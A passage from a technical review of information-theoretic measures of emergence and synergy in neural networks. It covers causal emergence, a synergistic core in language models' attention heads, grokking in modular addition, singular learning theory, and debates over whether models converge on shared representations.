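The full decomposition is hard to compute. The number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources, and Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at about five. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a practical criterion that avoids the decomposition. It takes the macro variable's information about its own future and subtracts what each part says about that future:

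Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ′)

Here t′ is later than t. In the parity example, every term in the sum is zero, so Ψ is 0.53 bits. A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a negative Ψ doesn't rule it out.

Ψ can fall below zero because it subtracts shared information more than once. Suppose ten parts are all copies of one bit that never changes, and V is that bit. V and each of the ten parts provide one bit of information about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. This system has no synergy, but even if it had a few bits, Ψ would still be negative, so it would not detect them. The problem is worse in larger systems, where more parts can share the same information.

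Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding back what the formula subtracts too many times. Their simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n parts share, which raises the score of the ten copies from −9 to 0. They tested it on simulated flocks of ten birds, with the centre of mass as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, the flock moved rigidly, and the correction raised its average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. For real schools of ten fish, the score rose from about 0 to 0.98.

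These corrected scores need careful interpretation because they again depend on how redundancy is defined. With MMI, the definition Sas and colleagues used, the fully corrected score is V's information about its own future minus the most informative part's information about V's future. The average of ten noisy thermometers in one room would have a positive score, since it predicts its own next value better than any one thermometer does. Sas and colleagues found a higher fully corrected score for the rigid flock than for the livelier one that people would usually call emergent. They describe the rigid case as emergence driven by redundancy.

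### Can a coarser description be more causal?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has developed a different way to compare a whole with its parts. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) measures how much a system's state affects what happens next. His measure, effective information (EI), is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when the system is set to each of its n states equally often. EI is high when each state reliably leads to a distinct successor. Noise lowers it, as does convergence, where many states lead to the same successor.

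Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and from D it always stays in D. If an experimenter sets the four states equally often, all four are equally likely at the next step, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Once we know which state the experimenter set, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for D and log₂3, or 1.58 bits, for each of the others, which averages to 1.19 bits. The EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

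Merging A, B and C into one state leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the EI is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information than the detailed one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. As more states like A, B and C are added, the detailed EI approaches zero, while the merged EI stays at 1 bit. Merging can also lower the EI. In an example from *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), one way of merging states raises it from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

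Noise is not essential. In Hoel's example of six deterministic AND gates, the best coarse description has 3 bits and the detailed one has 2.43, because many detailed states lead to the same successor. This matters for language models because their activations are usually a deterministic function of the input text.

The main objection is that the two descriptions involve different experiments. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) explains that an experimenter sets a merged state by choosing evenly among the detailed states inside it. In the four-state system, setting each merged state half of the time therefore means setting A, B and C one sixth of the time each and D half of the time. With those same frequencies, the detailed description also has an EI of 1 bit, and the gain disappears. Its EI was lower before only because the experimenter set D a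 quarter of the time instead of half. When the interventions match, no merged description can have more EI than the detailed one, because a summary of the states can't contain information that the states lack.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) reports simulations that fit this, with gains for many measures of causation and several choices of interventions. The one exception was the system's overall EI when the interventions matched how often each state actually occurred.

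In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) names Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and Scott Aaronson among the critics of uniform interventions. He still recommends them, because using the same frequencies at every scale would mean weighting a light switch and a light bulb by how many atoms each contains. But he agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on this assumption, and he changes the theory in two ways.

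The first change is to the measure, which is now determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when the successors are spread evenly over all the states. Both range from 0 to 1. The new score equals the EI divided by log₂n, the maximum EI for a system with n states. The old theory multiplied this score by log₂n, which gave descriptions with more states an advantage.

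Hoel's second change is to merge states step by step and credit each step with what it adds to the score, rather than look for one best scale. He discards any merged description that doesn't reproduce the detailed system's behaviour. The table shows this for the four-state system.

| Description | EI, all states set equally often | EI, D set half of the time | New score, all states set equally often |
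|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 |
| A and B merged | 0.92 | 1 | 0.58 |
| A, B and C merged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detailed description contributes 0.41, the first merger 0.17 and the second 0.42. Hoel also introduces a measure called emergent complexity, which captures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps. It is higher when intermediate scales contribute as well as the coarsest one.

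The new score survives the objection about interventions. If the experimenter sets D half of the time in every description, merging still raises the score from 0.5 to 1. But the EI is 1 bit out of a possible 2 before the merger and 1 bit out of a possible 1 after it, so the gain comes entirely from dividing by log₂n. Causal Emergence 2.0 therefore shows that the coarser description wastes less of its capacity, not that it has causal influence that the detailed one lacks.

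That result can still be useful, because a description without wasted detail is often a better explanation. But such a description can leave out things that matter. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later versions of the theory also require the merged states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's framework relies on assumptions that are rarely satisfied. Calculating his measures exactly requires the probability of every transition between states, and the number of ways to merge states grows extremely fast with the number of states. A language model has thousands of continuous activations in each layer, so an exact calculation is infeasible without drastic simplification. Hoel proposes a shortcut that avoids the search over mergers and suggests interpretability as a future use. He objects in turn that mutual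 information in observed data is a poor measure of causation, because it depends on how much the data vary. A chain of perfect copying gates has low mutual information if its input hardly ever changes, even though each gate fully controls the next.

### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to whole language models. They studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are sub-networks within a layer, only some of which process any given token.

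They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to writing dialogues, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each. For every token, they recorded the L2 norm (the length) of each head's output vector. This gave them a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

They then analyzed the heads in pairs, with the two heads' values at one token as the sources and their values at the next token as the target. Because the target also has two parts, they used an extension called integrated information decomposition, which classifies information into 16 amounts by how the heads carry it at each token. They measured synergy as the information that is synergistic at both tokens, and redundancy as the information that is redundant at both.

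Finally, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both, and scored each head by how far its synergy rank exceeded its redundancy rank. In every model, the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The early and late layers were mostly redundant. They call the middle region a synergistic core.

Saved copies of Pythia-1B from many points in its training show that the pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so it doesn't follow from the transformer architecture alone. Using a different measure, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy in every group of three first-layer heads it examined, across three models. This is consistent with the claim about early layers but does not test the claim about middle layers.

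The meaning of the scores is less clear. They are based on the length of each head's output vector, which doesn't depend on its direction, and most evidence suggests that language models encode features as directions. A head that outputs (3, 4) at one token and (−4, 3) at the next has the same length both times, although the two vectors are at right angles. The scores therefore measure how strongly heads respond, not what information they pass on. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they left out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a model's parameters.

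The study measures relationships between one token and the next, so it doesn't directly measure integration that happens while the model processes a single token, such as when a head in layer 20 combines the results of two heads in layer 10. It is also limited to pairs of heads. If three heads jointly determined something by their parity, any two of them would provide no information about it, and the method would miss the synergy.

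The score is also relative, so some heads must rank highest in any network, and a head can do so by having unusually low redundancy instead of high synergy. It is also not certain which definition of redundancy the study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they used Williams and Beer's original measure, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. Both definitions assign one bit of redundancy to two independent bits when the target is the pair, so both can inflate synergy.

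Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the result with an earlier study of the human brain, which used a similar method and found synergy concentrated in regions associated with complex thought and redundancy in sensory and motor regions. The model's network structure also resembles the brain's. Synergistic links gave short routes between heads across the whole model, while redundant links formed separate clusters. Similar results on the same measures do not show that the model and the brain perform similar computations.

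### Do the synergistic heads matter?

In one of three interventions, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated attention heads in order from most to least synergistic and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from those of the intact model. In all four models they tested, the predictions changed more than when they ablated heads in random order.

They also added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of heads. This lowered the models' accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage. This may be because other heads compensate for them, as happened when researchers disabled the three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, and not because the redundant heads contribute less.

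The third test was to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training favours its more successful attempts, updating the synergistic heads gave the highest accuracy on MATH. With supervised training on example solutions, there was no significant difference.

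They report the reinforcement learning result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The value was about 1.4 for synergistic heads compared with random heads, and about 5.0 compared with redundant heads. Both values are large, but g can be large because the spread is small, so it does not measure how many more problems the model solved.

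The way they selected results could also have raised g, because taking the best of several scores can make runs look more alike than they are. For each run, they tested six versions of the model saved between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported the one with the highest MATH score. (One description mentions five versions but lists six.) The reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high because they used the same test to choose the version and to measure its accuracy. They applied the same rule to all three groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

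The larger problem is that none of these experiments controls for layer position. Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, redundant heads are mostly near the two ends, and random heads come from all layers. The groups therefore differ in depth as well as synergy, and the study describes no comparison between heads at the same depth. If any set of middle-layer heads is especially important for mathematics, or especially useful to train, the results would look much the same even if synergy had no effect.

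It is unclear how much this matters. Some earlier studies found that models can lose middle layers with little harm, which would make the new result more surprising, though Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration. The result would be less surprising given other studies, which found that the middle layers hold the richest representations. A direct test would ablate the more synergistic half of the heads in each layer and, separately, the less synergistic half, so that both groups have the same distribution over layers.

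The contrast between the two kinds of training has a similar weakness. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning promoting generalisation while supervised training promotes memorisation. However, they used the MATH training problems for reinforcement learning and a different dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2, for supervised training, so the difference could come from the data as well as the method. Five runs per group may also be too few to detect a modest effect.

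So the study gives good evidence that training organises the strength of heads' responses differently across layers, and that the heads it ranks highest are important as a group, but much weaker evidence that their synergy makes them important.

### Should synergy be the test of emergence?

Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. AI researchers currently use "synergy" and "emergence" for anything from interactions between attention heads to teams of models that outperform a single model. Without a shared criterion, Riedl and Rosas argue, nobody can compare these claims or disagree about them productively. Synergy can be measured in any system with parts, and claims about it are falsifiable.

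Researchers have also applied the idea to groups of models. In one experiment, groups of ten language-model agents had to match a hidden target. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy over time even with plain instructions, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted their success. Groups did better when they had both, with agents taking different roles while pursuing the same goal.

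Riedl and Rosas answer four objections:

- Simpler measures such as mutual information may be enough. They agree that these are useful, but point out that mutual information cannot separate synergy from redundancy, so researchers need the distinction to interpret it.
- Other measures of joint behaviour are easier to compute. Riedl and Rosas welcome them as approximations. Some report only the balance between synergy and redundancy, which could be zero because both are absent or because both are large.
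- Other frameworks already study interactions among many parts. One is causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a simple model match interventions on the network. They consider these frameworks complementary, since none of them identifies which type of information an interaction carries about a target.
- Heads, agents and human-AI teams may have nothing important in common. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and say that experiments will have to show whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

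The criterion is very permissive. A single exclusive-or gate meets it, and so does a pocket calculator, because the last binary digit of a sum is the exclusive-or of the last binary digits of the two numbers. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if an AI prompts someone to recall a fact they would not have recalled alone. Few people would call these cases emergent.

It also differs from the criterion of Krakauer and colleagues, who require a short summary that screens off the details. Suppose a lamp is controlled by 20 switches, and a coin toss for each of the roughly one million settings determined whether the lamp is on. Hardly any switch gives any information about the lamp by itself, so nearly all the information is synergistic, yet no description much shorter than the full table predicts the lamp. Ten copies of a bit, by contrast, have a perfect one-bit summary and no synergy. A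 network could therefore pass either test and fail the other.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory doesn't specify which parts, target, timescale or measure of redundancy to use. They ask researchers to justify these choices, try alternatives and compare the results with a suitable baseline. They also warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a causal interaction. The study of the synergistic core meets these standards best in its choice of parts, because it tried alternatives and found the pattern in both heads and experts.

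The timescale can greatly change the size of an effect. In the parity example, the current parity provides 0.53 bits about the next step but only 0.08 bits about the state five steps later. The target matters just as much. Riedl and Rosas say that their criterion, unlike the abrupt "emergent abilities" of larger models, doesn't depend on how researchers score performance, but that holds only if the target isn't itself a score. Suppose a model's answer has two tokens and each is right half of the time, independently of the other. An all-or-nothing score is an AND gate, with 0.5 bits of synergy by MMI, while a count of the correct tokens has 1 bit.

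The choice of parts is the most serious difficulty for neural networks. If the target is the exclusive-or of two bits, X₁ and X₂, and those bits are the parts, all the information about the target is synergistic. But the same system can also be described by X₂ and the exclusive-or itself, which together contain exactly the same information as the original pair. With this choice, one part provides the whole answer and there is no synergy. Rosas and colleagues accept this and say that emergence in their theory is always relative to a particular division into parts.

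A residual stream has no natural division into parts. Its axes are arbitrary, and rotating them can change how much synergy there is between the coordinates. Neurons and attention heads are less arbitrary because the architecture fixes them. But if a network stores features in superposition, information that is synergistic between neurons may be unique to a single feature direction. A researcher who treats neurons as the parts could then find emergence where one who treats features as the parts finds a single component carrying the information.

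## How does distributed organisation form during training?

In the network that researchers have decoded most completely, a distributed code for numbers formed gradually over thousands of training steps, and performance on new problems jumped only near the end. Other studies of small networks also find internal changes that the training loss does not reveal. Language models may develop in the same way, but this is much less certain. Researchers also disagree about whether separately trained networks end up with the same organisation, partly because the answer depends on how they measure similarity.

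### A network that adds on a circle

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at them. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

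They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the others right.

The network adds by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock face. On a circle with 113 steps, 100 lies at 319 degrees and 50 at 159 degrees. Together they make 478 degrees, which is the same position as 118 degrees, or 37 steps. The network does this in three stages:

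1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

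The third stage needs only a dot product, because cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and the weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each c.

One circle would leave very little margin for error. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 37. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2. Each frequency gives nearly the top score to different wrong answers, so these high scores do not build up on any one of them.

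This is a distributed representation, since each number is a pattern over hundreds of neurons and each neuron responds to many numbers. But 433 of the 512 MLP neurons each mostly follow a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by ablation, and few circuits in language models have passed such a strict test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

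### What changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms, before it shows in behaviour. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memorisation alone.

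| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, even though the network was replacing its memorised answers with the rotation method, including for sums it already got right. Test accuracy jumped in the third phase, when the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. Until then, the memorised solution presumably kept adding arbitrary scores on unseen sums, which hid the rotation method the network had already learned.

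Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive the process. Once the training loss is near zero, the solution with smaller weights has the advantage, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok this task.

Varma and colleagues turned this idea into predictions in 2023. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while a general method stays about as efficient, so the general method should have the advantage above some dataset size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that their account correctly predicted two new effects. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it, and the other is "semi-grokking", in which the delayed improvement is only partial.

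An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore hide gradual change inside the network, but some of the internal changes here were also abrupt. During cleanup, the total size of the weights fell sharply, and so did the number of frequencies they were concentrated on. The smooth measures could be defined only after the finished network had been decoded. Nanda and colleagues say they still cannot predict when a jump will happen.

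### Is grokking a phase transition?

A measure that does not require decoding the network first would avoid the problem of hindsight. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tested synergy and redundancy as such measures. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97, divided the 250 hidden neurons into ten groups with similar activity, and calculated the O-information of every combination of groups. O-information is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. For example, it is +1 bit for three copies of a fair bit and −1 bit for two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. They took the lowest value in the network as its synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

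With weak weight decay, redundancy started high and synergy started low. Redundancy then fell rapidly as synergy rose, before both fell and rose again. As test accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy increased. With stronger weight decay, the temporary drop in both did not occur. Clauw and colleagues interpret the rise in synergy as neurons combining features into a general solution, and the later fall as the network removing unnecessary combinations.

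Clauw and colleagues also found a small early peak in synergy in runs that later grokked. Runs with very strong weight decay had lower synergy and never grokked. The peak could be a useful early sign of grokking, but the difference may arise only because very strong weight decay keeps a network from learning much. Their causal test was also inconclusive. The most synergistic neurons could learn the task when trained alone, but in the networks with the clearest rise in synergy, the remaining neurons did not do much worse. They call these findings preliminary.

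This evidence is not enough to show that grokking is a phase transition, as their title claims. In physics, a phase transition in a finite system is always somewhat smooth and becomes sharper as the system grows. Showing one in grokking would therefore require comparing networks or tasks of several sizes, but Clauw and colleagues used one modulus and one width. Some theorists have derived true phase transitions in simplified models of grokking. Others, according to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, which would involve no phase transition.

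### Grokking and the shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers an explanation of why one solution should replace another that fits the training data equally well. Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function. The theory measures how much freedom the weights have around a particular solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that solution's, then, for small ε and apart from a slowly changing factor,

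V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², any move away from the minimum raises the loss. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the loss. The settings then form a strip with area proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that the data fix fewer directions, and the solution is simpler in that sense.

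The link to learning comes from Bayesian statistics, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. The total probability of a region depends on how well it fits and on how large it is. For n examples, the negative logarithm of that probability is approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the region's lowest loss. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and have coefficients of 3 and 5. With 1,000 examples, the simpler one is about 1,000², or a million, times as probable. If the complex one has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example, it overtakes the simpler one at about 1,460 examples. The preferred solution can thus switch abruptly as the amount of data grows. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for simpler solutions internal model selection.

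Grokking happens with a fixed amount of data, so the theory predicts which solution Bayesian learning would favour but not when gradient descent will reach it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats these questions separately. The researchers trained two-layer networks on modular addition, using units that square their inputs, and estimated λ throughout training. Across 100 runs with the same settings, the average estimate peaked after the networks had fitted the training data, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. The estimates used only the training data, but they revealed a change that did not show up in training accuracy.

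That fits the idea of a move from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one. The evidence for this move is the measured curve, because the formulas Cullen and colleagues derive for the coefficient do not establish that the general solution is simpler. For the network in this experiment, with a modulus of 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorised solution and 80,896 for the general one, which would make the general solution more complex. However, the two figures are not comparable. The first assumes a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights, while the second is a reference value that would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct units.

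Until the end of grokking, an ordinary measure of the loss's curvature followed almost the same path as the learning coefficient λ, so λ added little information about the jump. Curvature then rose while λ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues think the network was still becoming simpler while the loss grew steeper in the directions that mattered.

### A summary that forms while the error falls

The learning coefficient describes how much freedom the weights have, but it does not identify a summary variable that predicts what the network will do. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) looked for such a variable in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network contains a reservoir of 500 units with fixed, random connections. The reservoir feeds a small bottleneck layer, and a linear readout then predicts the next input. Gradient descent trains the bottleneck,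 and a form of linear regression fits the readout.

The inputs came from three-variable systems, most of them chaotic. Rajpal and Goodman used a random rotation to spread each system's three variables over ten input channels, and they added noise. They trained the network on three systems under many rotations, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three systems it had never seen. The network with the bottleneck predicted both about equally well. The network without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed both tests.

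They conclude that the network needs to learn a low-dimensional representation to generalise. It performed best with ten units in the bottleneck, and their activity varied in about as many dimensions as the underlying systems have. But the bottleneck and the readout are both linear, so a single linear readout could compute anything they compute together. Because the readout has only ten outputs, a ten-unit bottleneck doesn't limit what the network can compute either. The advantage must therefore come from how the bottleneck is trained. Making the bottleneck larger than ten units raised the error only slightly, which also suggests that training the layer matters more than keeping it narrow.

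Rajpal and Goodman tracked Ψ, the emergence measure described earlier, which takes the information a summary carries about its own future and subtracts the information each unit carries about that future. The summary was the three main directions of variation in the bottleneck, and the units were those of the reservoir. While the prediction error fell steadily, Ψ first fell and then rose to its highest value. The reservoir's connections never changed, so the change in Ψ came from the bottleneck learning to extract a different summary, or coarse-graining, of the same units.

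Rajpal and Goodman then examined the two parts of Ψ separately, after adjusting for how predictable each system was. Networks made smaller errors when their summary better predicted its own future. Among networks whose summaries did this equally well, errors were smaller when individual units carried less information about the summary's future, meaning that the information was more widely distributed. These are correlations across trained networks, and they say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

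They link the minimum in Ψ to grokking, but the resemblance is loose. A network that groks keeps doing badly on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples, but in their later experiments with the same design, the error on unseen systems fell steadily from the start of training.

The July study also used recordings from eight rats that learned, over eight sessions, to alternate between the arms of a maze. Rajpal and Goodman trained a small decoder with its own bottleneck to predict each rat's position and speed from neurons in the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex. Across the sessions, Ψ again fell and then rose, and it reached its minimum before the decoder's error did. But the decoder produced the summary, so the result does not show that the rat's brain uses it. Eight sessions also provide few points for identifying a curve.

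### Similar summaries from different networks

In November, Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, asked whether reservoirs with different settings lead to the same summary. They kept the reservoir's random connections and varied five settings, including the strength of the connections and of the input, by up to 30% in each direction. This gave them 100 versions, and they repeated the whole experiment 20 times. They scored the results with

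Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the summary) / (information about the settings in the reservoir's activity)

A Λ of 1 means that the summary contains no information about which version produced it. On the training sequences, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, so the share of that information left in the summary fell from 22% to 4%. Half of this rise had happened by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and had completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40. So the summary became largely independent of the reservoir's settings before it became a good predictor of itself.

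Rajpal and Goodman tested which of these changes depended on the task by using two control targets, one shuffled in time and the other taken from a different sequence. With both, Λ still rose to about 0.85 before levelling off, and Ψ still fell but did not recover. The early changes therefore happened even when there was nothing useful to learn. Only the recovery in Ψ and the later part of the rise in Λ depended on the real task.

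Ψ stayed negative throughout, even after a correction for information shared by pairs of units, so it never met the criterion for causal emergence. Rajpal and Goodman attribute this to double counting across 500 units and interpret only the changes in Ψ. The experiment is therefore evidence of a trend in Ψ, but not of emergence itself.

Λ also uses a weaker standard than "the same representation" suggests, because it compares versions only by how much information the summary carries about the three underlying variables. Two networks could carry the same amount of information and encode it differently.

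### Do large models converge?

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even across different architectures and types of data, because they approach a shared statistical model of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that similarity between models correlates strongly with their performance, but that there is no consensus on what they are converging to.

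Much of the recent dispute is about measurement. Local scores count how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in another. Global scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. If two models both place cats near dogs and cars near lorries but differ in where they place animals as a group relative to vehicles, they would match locally but not globally.

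The size of a model and the number of layers compared can raise these scores even if the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling which items are paired across the two models and measuring how much similarity remains by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction larger models still agreed more on which items are neighbours (local agreement), but their agreement on how far apart items are (global similarity) no longer grew much with size.

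However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis claims the strictest form of agreement, while its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is one of the weakest.

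Similarity between trained language models is hard to interpret without a baseline from untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 after training, against 0.864 with random weights. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared statistics of language. The first conclusion holds for this score, but random layers tend to preserve similarities already in the input, so two untrained models can agree without having organised anything. The trained models could therefore have learned some of the same structure despite their lower score. The paper found most of the agreement in the layers that process the input, and more agreement on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

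*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts clustered together in three of four models, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. According to the paper, these results fit better with models learning which words occur together than with all of them learning the same deeper meanings, but they don't settle the question.

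Networks that produce the same outputs may compute them in very different ways. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued this in 2025 with the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They compared tiny networks that each draw one picture. People had bred some of them on a website by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and gradient descent had trained the others to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but changing a single weight in a bred network could alter the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening a skull's mouth. Similar changes in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture.

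A fractured representation encodes one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, several times in unconnected places. In an entangled representation, properties that should be independent affect one another. The hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce both. The comparison between bred and conventionally trained networks shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence about training in general. The bred networks had produced a long series of simpler pictures before the final one, so the two groups differed in more than the learning rule.

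Grokking is a counterexample to the strongest version of the hypothesis. Gradient descent with weight decay first produced a solution that stored each sum separately, then replaced it with a single method for all of them. The evidence for language models is ambiguous. Either a fractured representation or feature splitting would explain why Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature behind Haiku's "during" completions. Similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare activations, not the computations that produce them.

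### From small networks to language models

Nanda and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their network does one task with one circuit, while language models use many circuits for much harder tasks. Decoding their network took a lot of manual work, and the two progress measures apply only to this kind of network and task. Other researchers have produced grokking with images, text and molecules, so it is not limited to arithmetic, but it may not be common in ordinary training.

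Long delays between memorising and generalising are probably less common in large language models. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, and both losses fell sharply at the same time. Language models train on enormous amounts of text and usually see most of it only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first. They could still improve suddenly, and a mechanism could form gradually before a sudden improvement.

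Singular learning theory has been easier to apply to larger models than the analysis of rotations because it does not require knowing the algorithm. Changes in the learning coefficient mark stages of training in small language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether such measurements also show which parts of a larger model are forming a mechanism. The study used Pythia-1B, the open model in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues watched the synergistic core develop, and the task of closing nested brackets in the right order.

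The model learned this skill gradually and incompletely. At the end of training, it predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs as its bracket circuit. They then measured the shape of the loss around each component at 154 points in training.

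Ji and colleagues found a problem with the usual way of estimating the learning coefficient, which samples weight settings near the trained ones. In this model, the sampled settings changed each weight by several times its typical size and altered the predictions, so they no longer described the trained solution. When the researchers stayed close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on ordinary curvature, and everything else contributed about 0.03% at a typical setting.

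Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51, but mostly because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. Comparing each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Total curvature is therefore much better for detecting that the model is changing than for identifying which component is changing.

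A more selective measure, which counts the directions in a component's weights that the data constrain, followed individual components better overall but tracked the growth of the bracket circuit only weakly. At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficients ranked components in much the same order as ablation did on the artificial brackets, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

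## When is a high-level description true of a network?

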